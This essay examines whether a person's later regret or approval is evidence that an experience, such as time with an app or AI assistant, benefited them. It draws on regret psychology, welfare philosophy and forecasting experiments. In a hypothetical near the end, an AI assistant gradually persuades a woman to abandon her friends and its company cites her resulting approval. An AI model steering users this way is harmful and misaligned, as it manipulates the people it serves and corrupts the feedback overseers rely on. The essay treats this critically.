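# Regret and Later Endorsement as Evidence of What Benefited a User

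## What a question asked afterwards can measure

People often judge an experience differently later. Doctors, researchers and app makers collect these later judgements by asking questions such as "Was it worth it?" or "Do you regret it?", and many treat the answers as evidence of whether the experience benefited the person. Suppose a woman opens a video app at ten in the evening, planning to stay for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at eleven. When the app asks her to rate the session, she gives it five stars. A week later, she answers in a survey that the hour was not worth it. Someone who spends an hour talking to an AI assistant about a quarrel at work could change their mind in the same way.

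The company now has two conflicting answers. The later one may be better, because by then she has felt the effects of the lost sleep. It may also be worse, because she has forgotten how much she laughed or thinks a sensible adult should disapprove of spending an hour that way. To choose between them, the company has to know what each one measures.

### Regret and the feelings close to it

*A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) defines regret as an emotion of self-blame that people feel when they realise or imagine that their present situation would have been better had they decided differently. The person must have contributed to what happened, but their belief that another decision would have been better can be false, so they can regret a choice that was in fact the best one open to them.

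Disappointment doesn't require a choice, only a result that falls short of what someone hoped for. Zeelenberg and Pieters borrow an example from the psychologist Janet Landman, in which the Tooth Fairy forgets a child's lost tooth. The child is disappointed, and the parents regret the lapse. An earlier paper, *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 1998), linked regret to thoughts about how one's own behaviour might have been different. The two feelings also lead people to act differently. Among customers unhappy with a service, regret predicted switching to another provider, while disappointment predicted complaining and telling other people.

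Dissatisfaction is broader than regret. A person can be dissatisfied with a film and not regret going, because friends were there and nothing else was on. Zeelenberg and Pieters report a large survey of customers whom a service had failed, in which regret about choosing the service influenced later behaviour beyond the effect of general bad feeling towards it. A low satisfaction score is therefore a poor substitute for asking about regret.

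Guilt is harder to separate from regret. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt* (2008), gave 50 people a story about shoes left on a dark bathroom floor, in which either the reader or the reader's mother trips over them and breaks a foot. Average guilt, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.3 when readers hurt themselves and 7.8 when they hurt their mother. Average regret was 6.3 and 7.2, a difference too small to be reliable in a group of that size. People use "regret" for both kinds of harm, which makes it hard to use as evidence of what was good for the user. A man who regrets an evening with a chatbot may mean that it harmed him, or that his daughter was waiting for him.

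A survey measures only stated regret, which is a person's report that they wish they had chosen or acted differently. This can differ from what they feel, since people can report regret while feeling little emotion, or not mention regret they do feel. The stated regret may be about how they decided ("I should have read the reviews") or about the outcome, which Zeelenberg and Pieters treat as separate objects of regret.

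### Ratings, feelings and memories

Retrospective endorsement, the favourable counterpart of stated regret, is a later judgement that something was worth it, right or good for oneself. An immediate rating is a person's judgement of an interaction, given during it or as it ends, such as a thumbs-up or the five stars above. Immediate ratings matter a great deal in AI practice. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, in which raters compare candidate answers and say which they prefer, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Success, on this account, is whatever the user approves of at the end of the turn.

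An immediate rating is a user's verdict on the product. It is easy to confuse with momentary affect, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given minute, reported at that minute. The rating also depends a good deal on what users are asked to rate. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. At first, participants found versions that sought a relationship with the user 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided one. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings showed no gap overall and did not shift reliably over the month.

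Remembered utility is how good or bad an episode seems when the person looks back on it. The term comes from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), which contrasts it with "instant utility", meaning momentary affect. Remembered utility concerns how the episode felt, but endorsement takes in more than that. For example, a runner can remember a marathon as miserable and still be glad to have run it.

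### Welfare and benefit

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* groups theories of welfare into three families.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so something can benefit people only by changing how their lives feel. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked without your being able to tell they were fake. Many people think that plugging in would be a mistake even if they considered only their own good.

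Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Because people want foolish things on impulse, most versions of the theory give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires one would have with full information. Derek Parfit's example of a drug that brings no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning shows why. Someone who took the drug every day would satisfy a great many desires, but would hardly seem to have a good life.

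Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and not merely because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. Critics call this elitist because it implies that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. Some philosophers reply with a mixed view, in which the listed goods benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them.

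Benefit is a comparison. An hour with an app benefits someone if their welfare is higher with it than it would have been without it:

benefit = welfare with the hour − welfare without the hour

Nobody observes the second quantity for a particular person, because the evening happened only once. The result also depends on the time span, since the hour may be a gain if one counts until eleven o'clock and a loss if one counts until the following afternoon.

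### Four cases

Benefit and later judgement can come apart in both directions, which gives four combinations.

| | Endorses it later | Regrets it later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefited | A learner driver finds an assistant's practice questions tedious, passes the theory test and is glad of the hours spent. | A man leaves a party early, sleeps well and gets the job he interviews for in the morning. Photographs of the party make him wish he had stayed. |
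| Harmed | A man complains about his brother every night to a chatbot that agrees with him, and never makes the call that would have ended the quarrel. He says the chats did him good. | A woman scrolls until two, drives to work half asleep, dents the car and wishes she had gone to bed. |

The man with the chatbot is the hardest for a service to find, since nothing he reports distinguishes him from the learner driver. Suppose, hypothetically, that a service benefits 700 of its 1,000 users and harms the other 300, and that 90% of those it benefits and 60% of those it harms later endorse it. A survey would then find 810 endorsements (630 + 180), an 81% endorsement rate, but more than a fifth of those 810 people would be worse off for having used the service. Regret is a rather better sign of harm in this example, since 120 of the 190 people who regret using the service were harmed, compared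 with 300 of all 1,000 users. But 180 of the 300 harmed people report no regret.

The table simplifies real cases, in which people benefit a little or a lot, and the same person may endorse the outcome of a decision but regret how they made it.

### What else moves a later answer

At least seven things besides the benefit can change what a person says afterwards: new information about consequences, memory error, coping, comparison with alternatives, changed values, the wording of the question, and who replies.

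The best reason to ask users later whether advice helped them is that they have new information by then. At the end of a conversation about a tax return, nobody knows whether the advice was right, but the user does once the tax office writes back. Because the user now knows the outcome, their answer also reflects luck. Luck should count when judging whether the advice benefited this user, since an unlucky result is still a bad one, but it makes the answer less useful for deciding what advice to give the next user.

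Memory errors make answers less reliable when the question is asked later. Looking back on an episode, people give great weight to its most intense moment and its end, and very little to how long it lasted, so they may remember a dull hour of videos as a good one because the last video was funny.

Coping can lower regret without reducing the harm. Zeelenberg and Pieters argue that people try to get rid of regret by reversing the decision or repairing the damage if they can, and otherwise by managing, denying or suppressing the feeling. In a study they review, Wrosch and Heckhausen asked people about things they regretted never having done. Young adults who thought the matter had been in their control tended to try to change it, and their regret was milder. Among older adults, the same belief went with more intense regret, but they tended to see the matter as having been outside their control,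 which eased it. A low regret score from someone who can no longer change anything is therefore weak evidence that things went well.

Comparison can also produce regret where there was no harm. Zeelenberg and Pieters cite experiments in which merely choosing one option made people feel some regret immediately and find the rejected option more attractive. They also repeat an argument that someone who loses a bet regrets the stake, while someone who wins may regret not having staked more. The winner's regret is not evidence that the bet was harmful.

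People's values also change. Someone who takes up a religion at forty may regret most of what they enjoyed at twenty, and it isn't clear that their later judgment of those years is the better one. Philosophers have made related arguments about people who affirm a past mistake because it led to something they love, and about people who have learned to be content with very little.

What a question measures also depends on its wording. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, researchers asked participants to look back over five days of conversations and rate their agreement with three statements: that sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again. A participant could consistently agree with the first and disagree with the third, having already said what they needed to say. All three statements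 are about the decision to share, not whether the conversations were good for the participant. An item labelled "regret" can also measure something else. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), researchers used a scale on which the regret item reads "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available." Agreement with that item is a sign of attachment, so counting it as regret in the ordinary sense would reverse the finding.

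Not everyone who had an experience answers a follow-up about it, and usually some people don't. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial of a single chatbot session for people in distress after a separation. Of the treated participants who completed the survey that day, 61.7% reported a sudden insight during the session. Of those who replied seven days later, 55.7% did. Some people may have reconsidered their insight, or the mix of respondents may have changed, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone. The rate among the controls was 19.3% on the day and 22.8% a week later, well below the treated group's rate both times.

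### Four benchmarks in place of a gold standard

Researchers can check a thermometer against a more accurate one, but they have no better measure of welfare against which to check a user's later answers. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, and a benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe. Researchers therefore compare later answers with one of four substitutes.

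Summed momentary affect is the hedonist's choice. A person reports how they feel at regular intervals, as patients in one hospital study did every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, and the researcher adds up the reports. With ratings u₁, u₂, … uₙ at equal intervals, the total is

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

with every minute counting the same whenever it falls. The sum makes sense only if zero means "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", and Kahneman and colleagues argue that people recognise that point as reliably as they recognise "neither hot nor cold". Suppose the woman with the video app felt +2 for each of her 60 minutes and then, from tiredness, −1 for each of 180 minutes the next morning. Her total is 120 − 180 = −60, and her five stars covered only the first part. If later answers agree with such totals, people are reporting fairly faithfully how things felt. Whether that amounts to reporting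 their welfare is a further matter. Kahneman and colleagues themselves limit the method to cases where a separate value judgement has already made feeling the relevant criterion.

A second benchmark is what people choose when they can bind themselves in advance. On a Sunday afternoon, a user might accept a limit on the app that she cannot lift on Monday night. If the people who regret their use are also the ones who accept such limits, their regret matches something they wanted beforehand, away from the app, and were willing to give up some freedom to get. That points to a self-control problem, in which people plan one thing and do another when the moment comes. This evidence carries a lot of weight for a desire theorist. A hedonist should be more careful, because a choice is good evidence of how things feel only if the chooser knows how they feel. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a man with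 profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He forgets the shock each day, so he has no preference between them.

Objective outcomes are things that someone other than the user can check, such as hours slept, money saved or an exam passed. If later answers agreed with these outcomes, that would show that the answers carry information about the world as well as about the respondent's mood. An objective list theorist would look for this evidence first. Agreement is weaker evidence when respondents already know the outcome. A student who has just seen a good mark may praise the tutor because of the mark, and the agreement then shows only that the student knew the mark. Anderson and colleagues include reduced regret in their list of long-run outcomes that AI systems should aim for, next to progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. Reduced regret may belong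 there as a goal, but it cannot also serve as an independent check on what people say they regret.

Broader well-being scores measure how a person's life is going, without asking about the app. *Living with AI Companions* uses a typical one, which averages six items on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging, with negative feelings and loneliness reverse-scored. Answers to the six items were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 in the first wave and 0.89 in the second), but the items could still miss part of what makes a life go well. Because they cover both feelings and relationships, they do not commit the researcher to one theory of welfare. If users who approved of the product also had higher well-being scores, that would show that approval goes along with a life that is going better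 by the person's own account. But a cheerful person may give favourable answers about both the product and their life, so the comparison is much stronger when the researcher has randomly assigned people to use the product or not.

These scores are also insensitive to small effects. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. The advice may have been of little value, or 20 minutes may be too little time to affect such a score. The woman's one hour of videos would almost certainly have no visible effect on her score, which becomes informative only if she watches that much regularly.

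## Philosophical arguments about whether later approval shows benefit

Later approval of an experience may not show that it benefited someone, even when forgetting, luck and bad wording haven't affected the answer. Suppose a woman remembers an experience accurately, knows what followed from it, and sincerely says she is glad it happened. Several philosophers have argued that she might have been better off without it, but that her gladness can still be reasonable.

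### Being glad of the worse option

People often make decisions by predicting how they will look back on them. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) starts with an evening when she has to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She predicts that if she stays in and writes, she will be glad the next day, so she concludes that she should write.

"Glad" here means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels happy about it. The reasoning looks good, but Harman applies it to cases where the conclusion looks wrong.

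A fourteen-year-old girl wonders whether to have a baby now. She knows that it would make her education harder and that she would be a better mother later. She also knows that once the child exists, she will love him and be glad she didn't wait. By this reasoning, she should conceive now. In another case, parents are deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that helps many deaf people to hear speech. If they decide against it, he will probably grow up happy, with friendships and a character shaped by his deafness. They will love the man he has become and won't wish he had turned into somebody quite different. It seems to follow that they should refuse the implant.

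Harman sets aside cases where later gladness is unreasonable or comes from misleading evidence, such as a drug that makes people pleased with ruinous choices. The young mother is not misled. She can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still prefer the life with this child.

According to Harman, the reasoning depends on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer it, and you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what you can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom you love, and that changes. At fourteen the girl does not yet love this child, so she doesn't have the reason she will later have for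 wanting him to exist.

A quicker objection is that the girl would be glad whether or not she had a baby at fourteen. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that one. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong with the girl's reasoning, but thinks it doesn't explain the mistake. People who expect to be glad either way usually conclude that they can't choose wrongly, but a girl can choose wrongly by having a baby at fourteen.

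The strength of someone's later approval is also an unreliable guide to which choice was better. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping, and whose whole family would be considerably worse off if she had a fifth child. She will be intensely glad of the child if she has it, but only mildly glad to have been prudent if she doesn't. Since the worse choice would get the stronger approval, a rating of five doesn't necessarily indicate more benefit than a four.

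The deafness case is more controversial. Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, does not accept that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Harman needs that claim for her strongest conclusion, that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The teenager's case can't establish that conclusion, since having the baby was at least good for the baby. But it does show that someone can reasonably be glad of an outcome that was worse for her, which is enough for a service that only wants to know whether it benefited the person answering.

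Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually a good sign. When someone is deciding whether to work on a paper, the fact that things will go better if she works explains both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Later gladness is unreliable when it has another source, such as love for a particular person or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

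### How attachment blocks regret

R. Jay Wallace's book *The View from Here* (2013) offers an explanation of why the young mother cannot regret her decision. When people unconditionally affirm something, such as a child they love or the work that gives their life meaning, they commit themselves to affirming whatever had to happen for it to exist. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the *London Review of Books*, repeats an example where it does not apply. A father celebrates the firefighter who rescued his children but deeply regrets the carelessness that started the fire, because he would much rather there had been no fire and no rescue.

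Wallace separates whether we regret a decision from whether it was justified. Suppose a friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, and the plane you miss then crashes. You can't regret missing it, but he should have kept his promise. Similarly, a woman who met her husband through an app that otherwise wasted three years of her evenings is unlikely to say she wishes she had never installed it, but her answer would mostly reflect how she feels about her husband.

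Wallace thinks that if someone's grandparents met in a refugee camp, that person's attachment to their own life may commit them to affirming the war. Nagel replies that affirmation has something like a statute of limitations. Reviewing *The View from Here* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Alan Thomas objects that Wallace does little to defend the affirmation dynamic and doubts that it fits his treatment of mixed cases. One of these is a painter resembling Gauguin, who deserts his family and does great work in Tahiti. Wallace thinks the painter should feel deeply ambivalent, because his family still has a complaint against him. Thomas argues that if wholehearted affirmation rules out regret, the painter's final verdict can't include both affirmation and regret.

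Neither objection affects the modest claim that matters for surveys, which is that people who are attached to what came of a choice find it hard to wish they had chosen differently, however much they lost by it. If Wallace is right about the painter, the painter has no good answer to a yes-or-no question about regret.

### Choosing for someone else

Parents sometimes defend a decision by telling a child "you'll be glad I did it". In a passage that Howard quotes, Gerald Dworkin treats parental restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see their wisdom, and calls this "future-oriented consent". The psychiatrist Alan Stone's "thank you" theory applies a similar idea to compulsory treatment.

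Howard sees why the child's own eventual view looks like a fair standard, since a small child can't judge the value of piano lessons and adults disagree about what is best for children. She prefers to talk about endorsement, by which she means endorsing the decision as well as its result. If a father quadruples the college fund by gambling it on slot machines, his child may be happy to have the money and still think the decision was indefensible.

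Howard then retells a story from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family explained on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. She thinks the father was obviously not justified in breaking his son's legs, even if he correctly predicted that his son would be grateful.

John Rawls had raised a similar worry about a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. The treatment would be justified by the patient being glad of it later, but she would be glad only because she had the treatment. According to this circularity objection, an intervention can't be justified by approval that exists only because of the intervention.

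Howard thinks Rawls draws his conclusion too quickly, since education also shapes the values that lead people to approve of it later. She thinks whether later approval shows benefit depends on how the approval came about. Someone who is glad she had piano lessons can explain what she has gained from music and defend those reasons without mentioning how she came to hold them. A patient whose approval was implanted has no such reasons.

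Howard's remedy is to compare the attitudes that would follow from each option. A choice gains support if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The case of the clown's son is simpler, because he would reasonably be glad if his father left his legs alone, whereas gladness about broken legs would be suspect. The deaf child would probably be glad either way, so his parents have to decide on other grounds. Small choices need the same comparison, because someone who is glad to have spent the evening on a paper might have been just as glad to spend it with an old friend.

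Harman treats later gladness as evidence of benefit unless something defeats it, while Howard wants further support before relying on it. Harman had also considered a rule much like Howard's but left open whether to accept it, because people may sometimes reasonably regret what was in fact best. If they do, comparing both options could mislead too. In any case, a survey of a product's users covers only one option. To learn about the other, a researcher would have to ask people who went without the product whether they are glad they did.

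### Learning to like what is left

Howard distrusts the clown's gladness because it may be an adaptive preference. She follows Jon Elster, who calls preferences adaptive when a person's options shrink and their wants shrink to match without their noticing. His illustration is the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Such preferences are unreliable because of how they formed, regardless of what they are for. Martha Nussbaum's version, as Howard describes it, also requires that people end up preferring something worse, so applying it requires a view about what is better. Amartya Sen was concerned that people who have been poor all their lives may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, in which case a measure of welfare based on their satisfaction will understate how badly off they are.

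Even if the clown's father thought clowning was the best job in the world, he could see that breaking his son's legs would rule out many other lives. He also couldn't tell in advance whether his son would love clowning or merely make the best of it.

The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to misuse, because it lets an observer explain away the contentment of anyone in difficult circumstances. Howard argues that the deaf child's mother can reasonably refuse to apply it to him. Deafness makes some goals harder to reach without necessarily ruling them out, and some of the hardship comes from how other people treat deaf people. Harman's argument doesn't depend on the idea. She thinks the deaf adult's preference for his own life is reasonable, and denies only that it shows he was better off deaf. Her objection would therefore remain even if a researcher could prove that an approval was not adaptive.

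### When the experience changes the judge

Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes L. A. Paul's definitions of two ways an experience can transform someone. In an epistemic transformation, a new kind of experience teaches someone something they could not have learned without it. In a personal transformation, an experience changes someone's point of view enough to revise their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both.

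An epistemic transformation is a reason to trust the later answer, since the person now knows what the experience is like. A personal transformation makes that answer harder to interpret. Harman's example is joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being what others would call lazy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. She expects that the army would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would come to value the change. She would then approve by standards she got from the army, which would have replaced the standards by which she disapproves now.

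*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that people's own judgements may not settle a choice between very different lives, because people might be happy with either one. It suggests that looking directly at welfare may settle the choice, although it is unclear whether such different lives can be compared.

Harman is more optimistic about learning from people who have already had the experience. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), she imagines a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it reports an amazing experience, is glad they opened it, and seems to be living a more fulfilling life. It would be rational to open the box without knowing what is inside. The signs of a fulfilling life matter because they are separate from what people say about the box.

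She admits that parents may be less reliable, since they can infer "my life is better for it" from "I'm glad my child exists". She suggests asking what their judgement is based on. A father who says he can't imagine life without his daughter is describing his attachment, but if he says he used to be lonely and isn't now, he gives some evidence about how his life is going.

### Approval that a system has produced

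Suppose a woman talks to a company's AI assistant every evening for a year. Its replies gradually persuade her that talking to it is better than spending evenings with her friends, and she stops seeing them. At the end of the year, she tells the company that the conversations did her good, and the company cites her answer as evidence of benefit.

The usual reason to trust her is that she knows more than she did in January. She has learned what a year of these evenings is like, but not what a year with her friends would have been like, and much of what she believes about that came from the assistant. If its replies misled her, her answer is the kind of misleading evidence that Harman excludes. Even if every reply was accurate, she may be attached to the assistant, or unable to identify with the more sociable person she would have been.

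Dworkin's wager gives the company even less support, because the company can influence whether the woman later approves. Dworkin was also writing about children, whereas the company could have asked this woman in January what she wanted. Howard's question about how the approval arose is more useful. If the woman says that she sleeps better and has finished her degree, someone else can check those reasons, and they support the company's claim better than her approval does. If she can say only that she has come to see things this way, Rawls's objection applies.

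L. W. Sumner's theory of welfare excludes her answer more directly. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he identifies welfare with authentic happiness, meaning that a person is satisfied with their life and that this self-assessment is informed and autonomous. An assessment isn't autonomous if it reflects values that came from manipulation or indoctrination. This condition is hard to apply because "yes, it did me good" sounds the same whether or not it is autonomous. Asking her to check helps little, since she would use the values in question. Someone else has to find out how she came by them and decide where persuasion became manipulation.

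Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without taking options away: a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) argues that this test works well when people had clear wishes beforehand, like a heart patient who wants to take his pills but forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. It also works for people who know they have a self-control problem, such as a smoker who wishes he had never started and quits because of graphic warnings on the packet. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some self-control issue.

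The test is much less helpful when the nudge creates the preference. Mary, for example, prefers whichever health plan is her default, whether it is the cheap one or the expensive one. Sunstein himself brings up the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother. He thinks the test still rules out nudges that people dislike afterwards, but to choose between Mary's two plans he would look directly at welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.

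Another of Sunstein's examples is closer to the case of the woman with the assistant. Jonathan liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. Like her, he approved of the change in his preference. His case differs from hers because we know, without asking him, that talking on the phone while driving is dangerous.

In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden defends his earlier charge that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their test. Sunstein had described a patient, Thomas, who will be happy with whatever his doctor advises about an operation. In a passage that appears in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sugden observes that, on Sunstein's reading, any nudge that changes Thomas's decision can be said to make him better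 off as judged by himself.

If an answer would be favourable whatever happened, it is not evidence. Take again the hypothetical service that benefits 700 of its 1,000 users and harms 300. Among users who endorse it, the odds that it benefited them are

(700 ÷ 300) × (endorsement rate among the benefited ÷ endorsement rate among the harmed)

If a service is later endorsed by 90% of the users who benefited from it and 60% of those who didn't, the odds that an endorsing user benefited are 3.5 to 1. If the service then finds a way to get 95% of both groups to endorse it, those odds fall to about 2.3 to 1, the same as before any survey, even though the overall endorsement rate rises from 81% to 95%.

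A user's later approval can be evidence of benefit even if the system caused it. A good piano teacher, for example, causes her pupils to approve of their lessons later. Their approval would not be evidence of benefit if pupils harmed by the lessons would approve just as often.

### What theories of welfare imply about a later endorsement

For a hedonist, the woman's answer in December is evidence of how the year felt, though possibly weak evidence, since people also endorse marathons that made them miserable. Looking back with approval can itself be pleasant, and that pleasure counts like any other, even if the assistant produced it. On this view, she benefited if she has felt better overall than she would have with her friends.

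A desire theorist can treat the endorsement as part of her welfare. If she is glad of the year, she wants it to have gone as it did, and it did, so she has what she wants. Philosophers disagree about whether getting what you want about the past benefits you. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, argues that it does. His example is Helen, who sang karaoke as a student without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. If she did, Choo thinks she benefits at fifty, when she has the desire. Concurrentists deny this because they think people benefit only if they have the desire when the desired thing happens.

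If Choo is right, the company gives the woman a little welfare simply by getting her to want the year she had. But benefit is a comparison. Let w₁ be the rest of her welfare with the assistant, w₀ the rest of her welfare without it, and e the value of being glad afterwards. If she would have been equally glad either way, then

benefit = (w₁ + e) − (w₀ + e) = w₁ − w₀

and her endorsement makes no difference to the result.

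In Choo's example of a desire about the future, Gary wants at twenty-one to live in Japan, loses interest, and is living there at thirty because his company requires it. Choo thinks that getting what he used to want does not benefit him. The same reasoning implies, more strangely, that once the woman has stopped wanting to see her friends, fulfilling her old wish to see them does not benefit her. A desire theorist who dislikes this result can appeal to what she would want if she were fully informed, but then her actual answer is only evidence of what she would want.

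An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good would hold that losing her friends was bad for her, whatever she says in December. Her answer is still useful evidence if she is good at noticing whether her life contains the things on the list. On the mixed view, friendship benefits her only if she also enjoys or wants it, but approving of the year doesn't give her that benefit if the friends are gone.

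Sumner comes closest to equating welfare with endorsement. But his theory is about a person's satisfaction with their life, and someone can think an app was worth using while being dissatisfied with their life, or the reverse.

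## Experiments on predicted and experienced regret

The fourteen-year-old in Harman's example correctly predicts that if she has the child, she will be glad she did. Psychologists have tested many predictions about future feelings, and people are often less accurate than she is. *Affective forecasting* (2022), a research review by the Happier Lives Institute, reports that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad but expect the feeling to be stronger than it is.

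Before a choice, a service can ask people only about anticipated regret, which is the regret they expect to feel if the choice turns out badly. Once they know the outcome, it can ask about experienced regret, which is the regret they actually feel. The two often differ, though not always in the same direction.

### Near misses in a contest and on the subway

Most people expect to feel more regret if they miss a flight by five minutes than if they miss it by an hour. After a narrow miss, it is easy to imagine having caught the plane and to blame yourself for whatever made you late.

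Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, tested this expectation in four studies. One used a contest modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*; Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) describe the study in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*. Students made two guesses at the order of household products by price and entered the guess they thought more likely to be right. Some students then predicted how much regret they would feel if the guess they had rejected turned out to be correct, a narrow loss. Others predicted how they would feel if both guesses were wrong. The remaining students played the game and lost in one of these two ways.

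The students who made predictions expected a narrow loss to cause more regret than a clear one, but those who lost narrowly felt no more regret than those who lost clearly. A press release about the paper, Innovations Report's *Regrets, we've really had a few*, describes the two groups as feeling "equally little regret".

The other three studies involved subway riders. Before their train arrived, riders predicted that they would feel more regret if they just missed it than if they missed it by a wide margin. Riders who had actually missed a train reported about the same regret in both cases. Riders also overestimated how much more they would blame themselves after a near miss.

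Self-blame probably explains much of the error. Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting with your head, not your heart*, summarise the argument that people overestimate the effect of self-blame, so they expect the most regret where blaming themselves would be easiest. A woman on her way to a train may expect to blame herself for stopping to buy coffee if she misses it. If she then misses it by ten seconds, she may mostly blame the man who blocked the escalator.

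These studies compared near misses with clear misses and found that people overestimated the extra regret a near miss would bring. Gilbert and colleagues conclude more broadly that people are less susceptible to regret than they imagine. They suggest that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying "emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

### Coping that people don't foresee

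People are good at finding ways to feel better about what has happened to them. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) gives several examples, including voters who notice the strengths of a candidate they opposed once that candidate has won, and high school students who become acutely aware of a college's weaknesses after it rejects them. Psychologists call the mental processes responsible the psychological immune system. These processes reinterpret bad outcomes so that they hurt less, mostly without the person noticing.

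Immune neglect is the failure to take this into account when predicting one's feelings. In an experiment that Gilbert and Ebert describe, participants received an unflattering assessment of their personality from either a clinician or a computer. The computer's assessment upset them less, presumably because it was easier to dismiss. But people who only predicted their reactions expected both to upset them equally. In another study, participants who pretended that someone had written a negative assessment of them failed to foresee how readily real recipients would discount it and criticise its source.

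Another cause of exaggerated predictions is focalism, the tendency to overestimate how much one will think about an event and underestimate the effect of everything else. People who imagine losing a contest focus on the contest and overlook the everyday activities that would also occupy them after a real loss. Their predictions can therefore depend on what they think about first.

Ebert, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Forecasting and Backcasting*, asked 99 students to imagine winning $1,000 for car expenses and to predict how happy they would be one or two weeks later. Some students first predicted how they would feel on hearing the news, and others first predicted how they would feel at the later date without the win. Students who started with the later date predicted more happiness, averaging 7.73 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.85 among those who started with the news. Thinking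 first about an ordinary day made the prize seem more important. When students listed their thoughts, 26 of the 47 who had started with the later date mentioned only the prize, compared with 13 of the 46 who had started with the news.

Although this experiment was about happiness, not regret, it suggests that a company could get noticeably different predictions from its users just by changing the order of two questions.

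### When regret is stronger than expected

Fernandez-Duque and Landers doubted that near misses are as harmless as the 2004 contest suggested. Losers in that contest had been offered a small consolation prize, which may have helped them think of the loss as a minor win. So the researchers ran a similar contest without the prize for losers.

They recruited 92 psychology students, who tried to put seven products in order of price. Half the conditions involved a real chance to win $10, and a computer told these students that they had lost narrowly or clearly. In the other conditions, students knew there was no money at stake and only imagined losing. All of them marked their regret on a line 225 millimetres long. The averages, in millimetres, were:

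| | Imagined the loss | Experienced the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow loss | 104 | 146 |
| Clear loss | 69 | 66 |

In this contest, people who lost narrowly felt far more regret than people who lost clearly, and more than other students had predicted they would feel. Perhaps those students didn't try very hard to imagine losing, because they knew they weren't playing for money. To check this, the researchers asked a small extra group to play as real contestants and predict their regret. Their average prediction was 87, which was even further below what narrow losers felt than the first group's predictions.

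People's later choices also fit their self-reports. Everyone then played a card game in which they could stop and keep their winnings or risk them for another dollar. Of the 18 people who had experienced a narrow loss, 14 stopped, compared with 6 of the 18 who had imagined one. This makes it less likely that the self-reports differed only because the two groups used the line differently.

These averages leave out 23 students who didn't believe what they had been told about the games, and 12 of them came from the group of 30 told that they had lost narrowly. The doubters in that group reported an average regret of 95, compared with 146 among the believers. Putting them back gives

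(18 × 145.5 + 12 × 95) ÷ 30 ≈ 125

which is still above the 104 that people imagined, but by about half as much. There is a good reason to leave doubters out, since someone who thinks the result was rigged has no choice of their own to regret. On the other hand, deciding that the game was rigged is also a convenient way to stop blaming yourself. If some students became suspicious for that reason, the exclusions removed people who had coped well.

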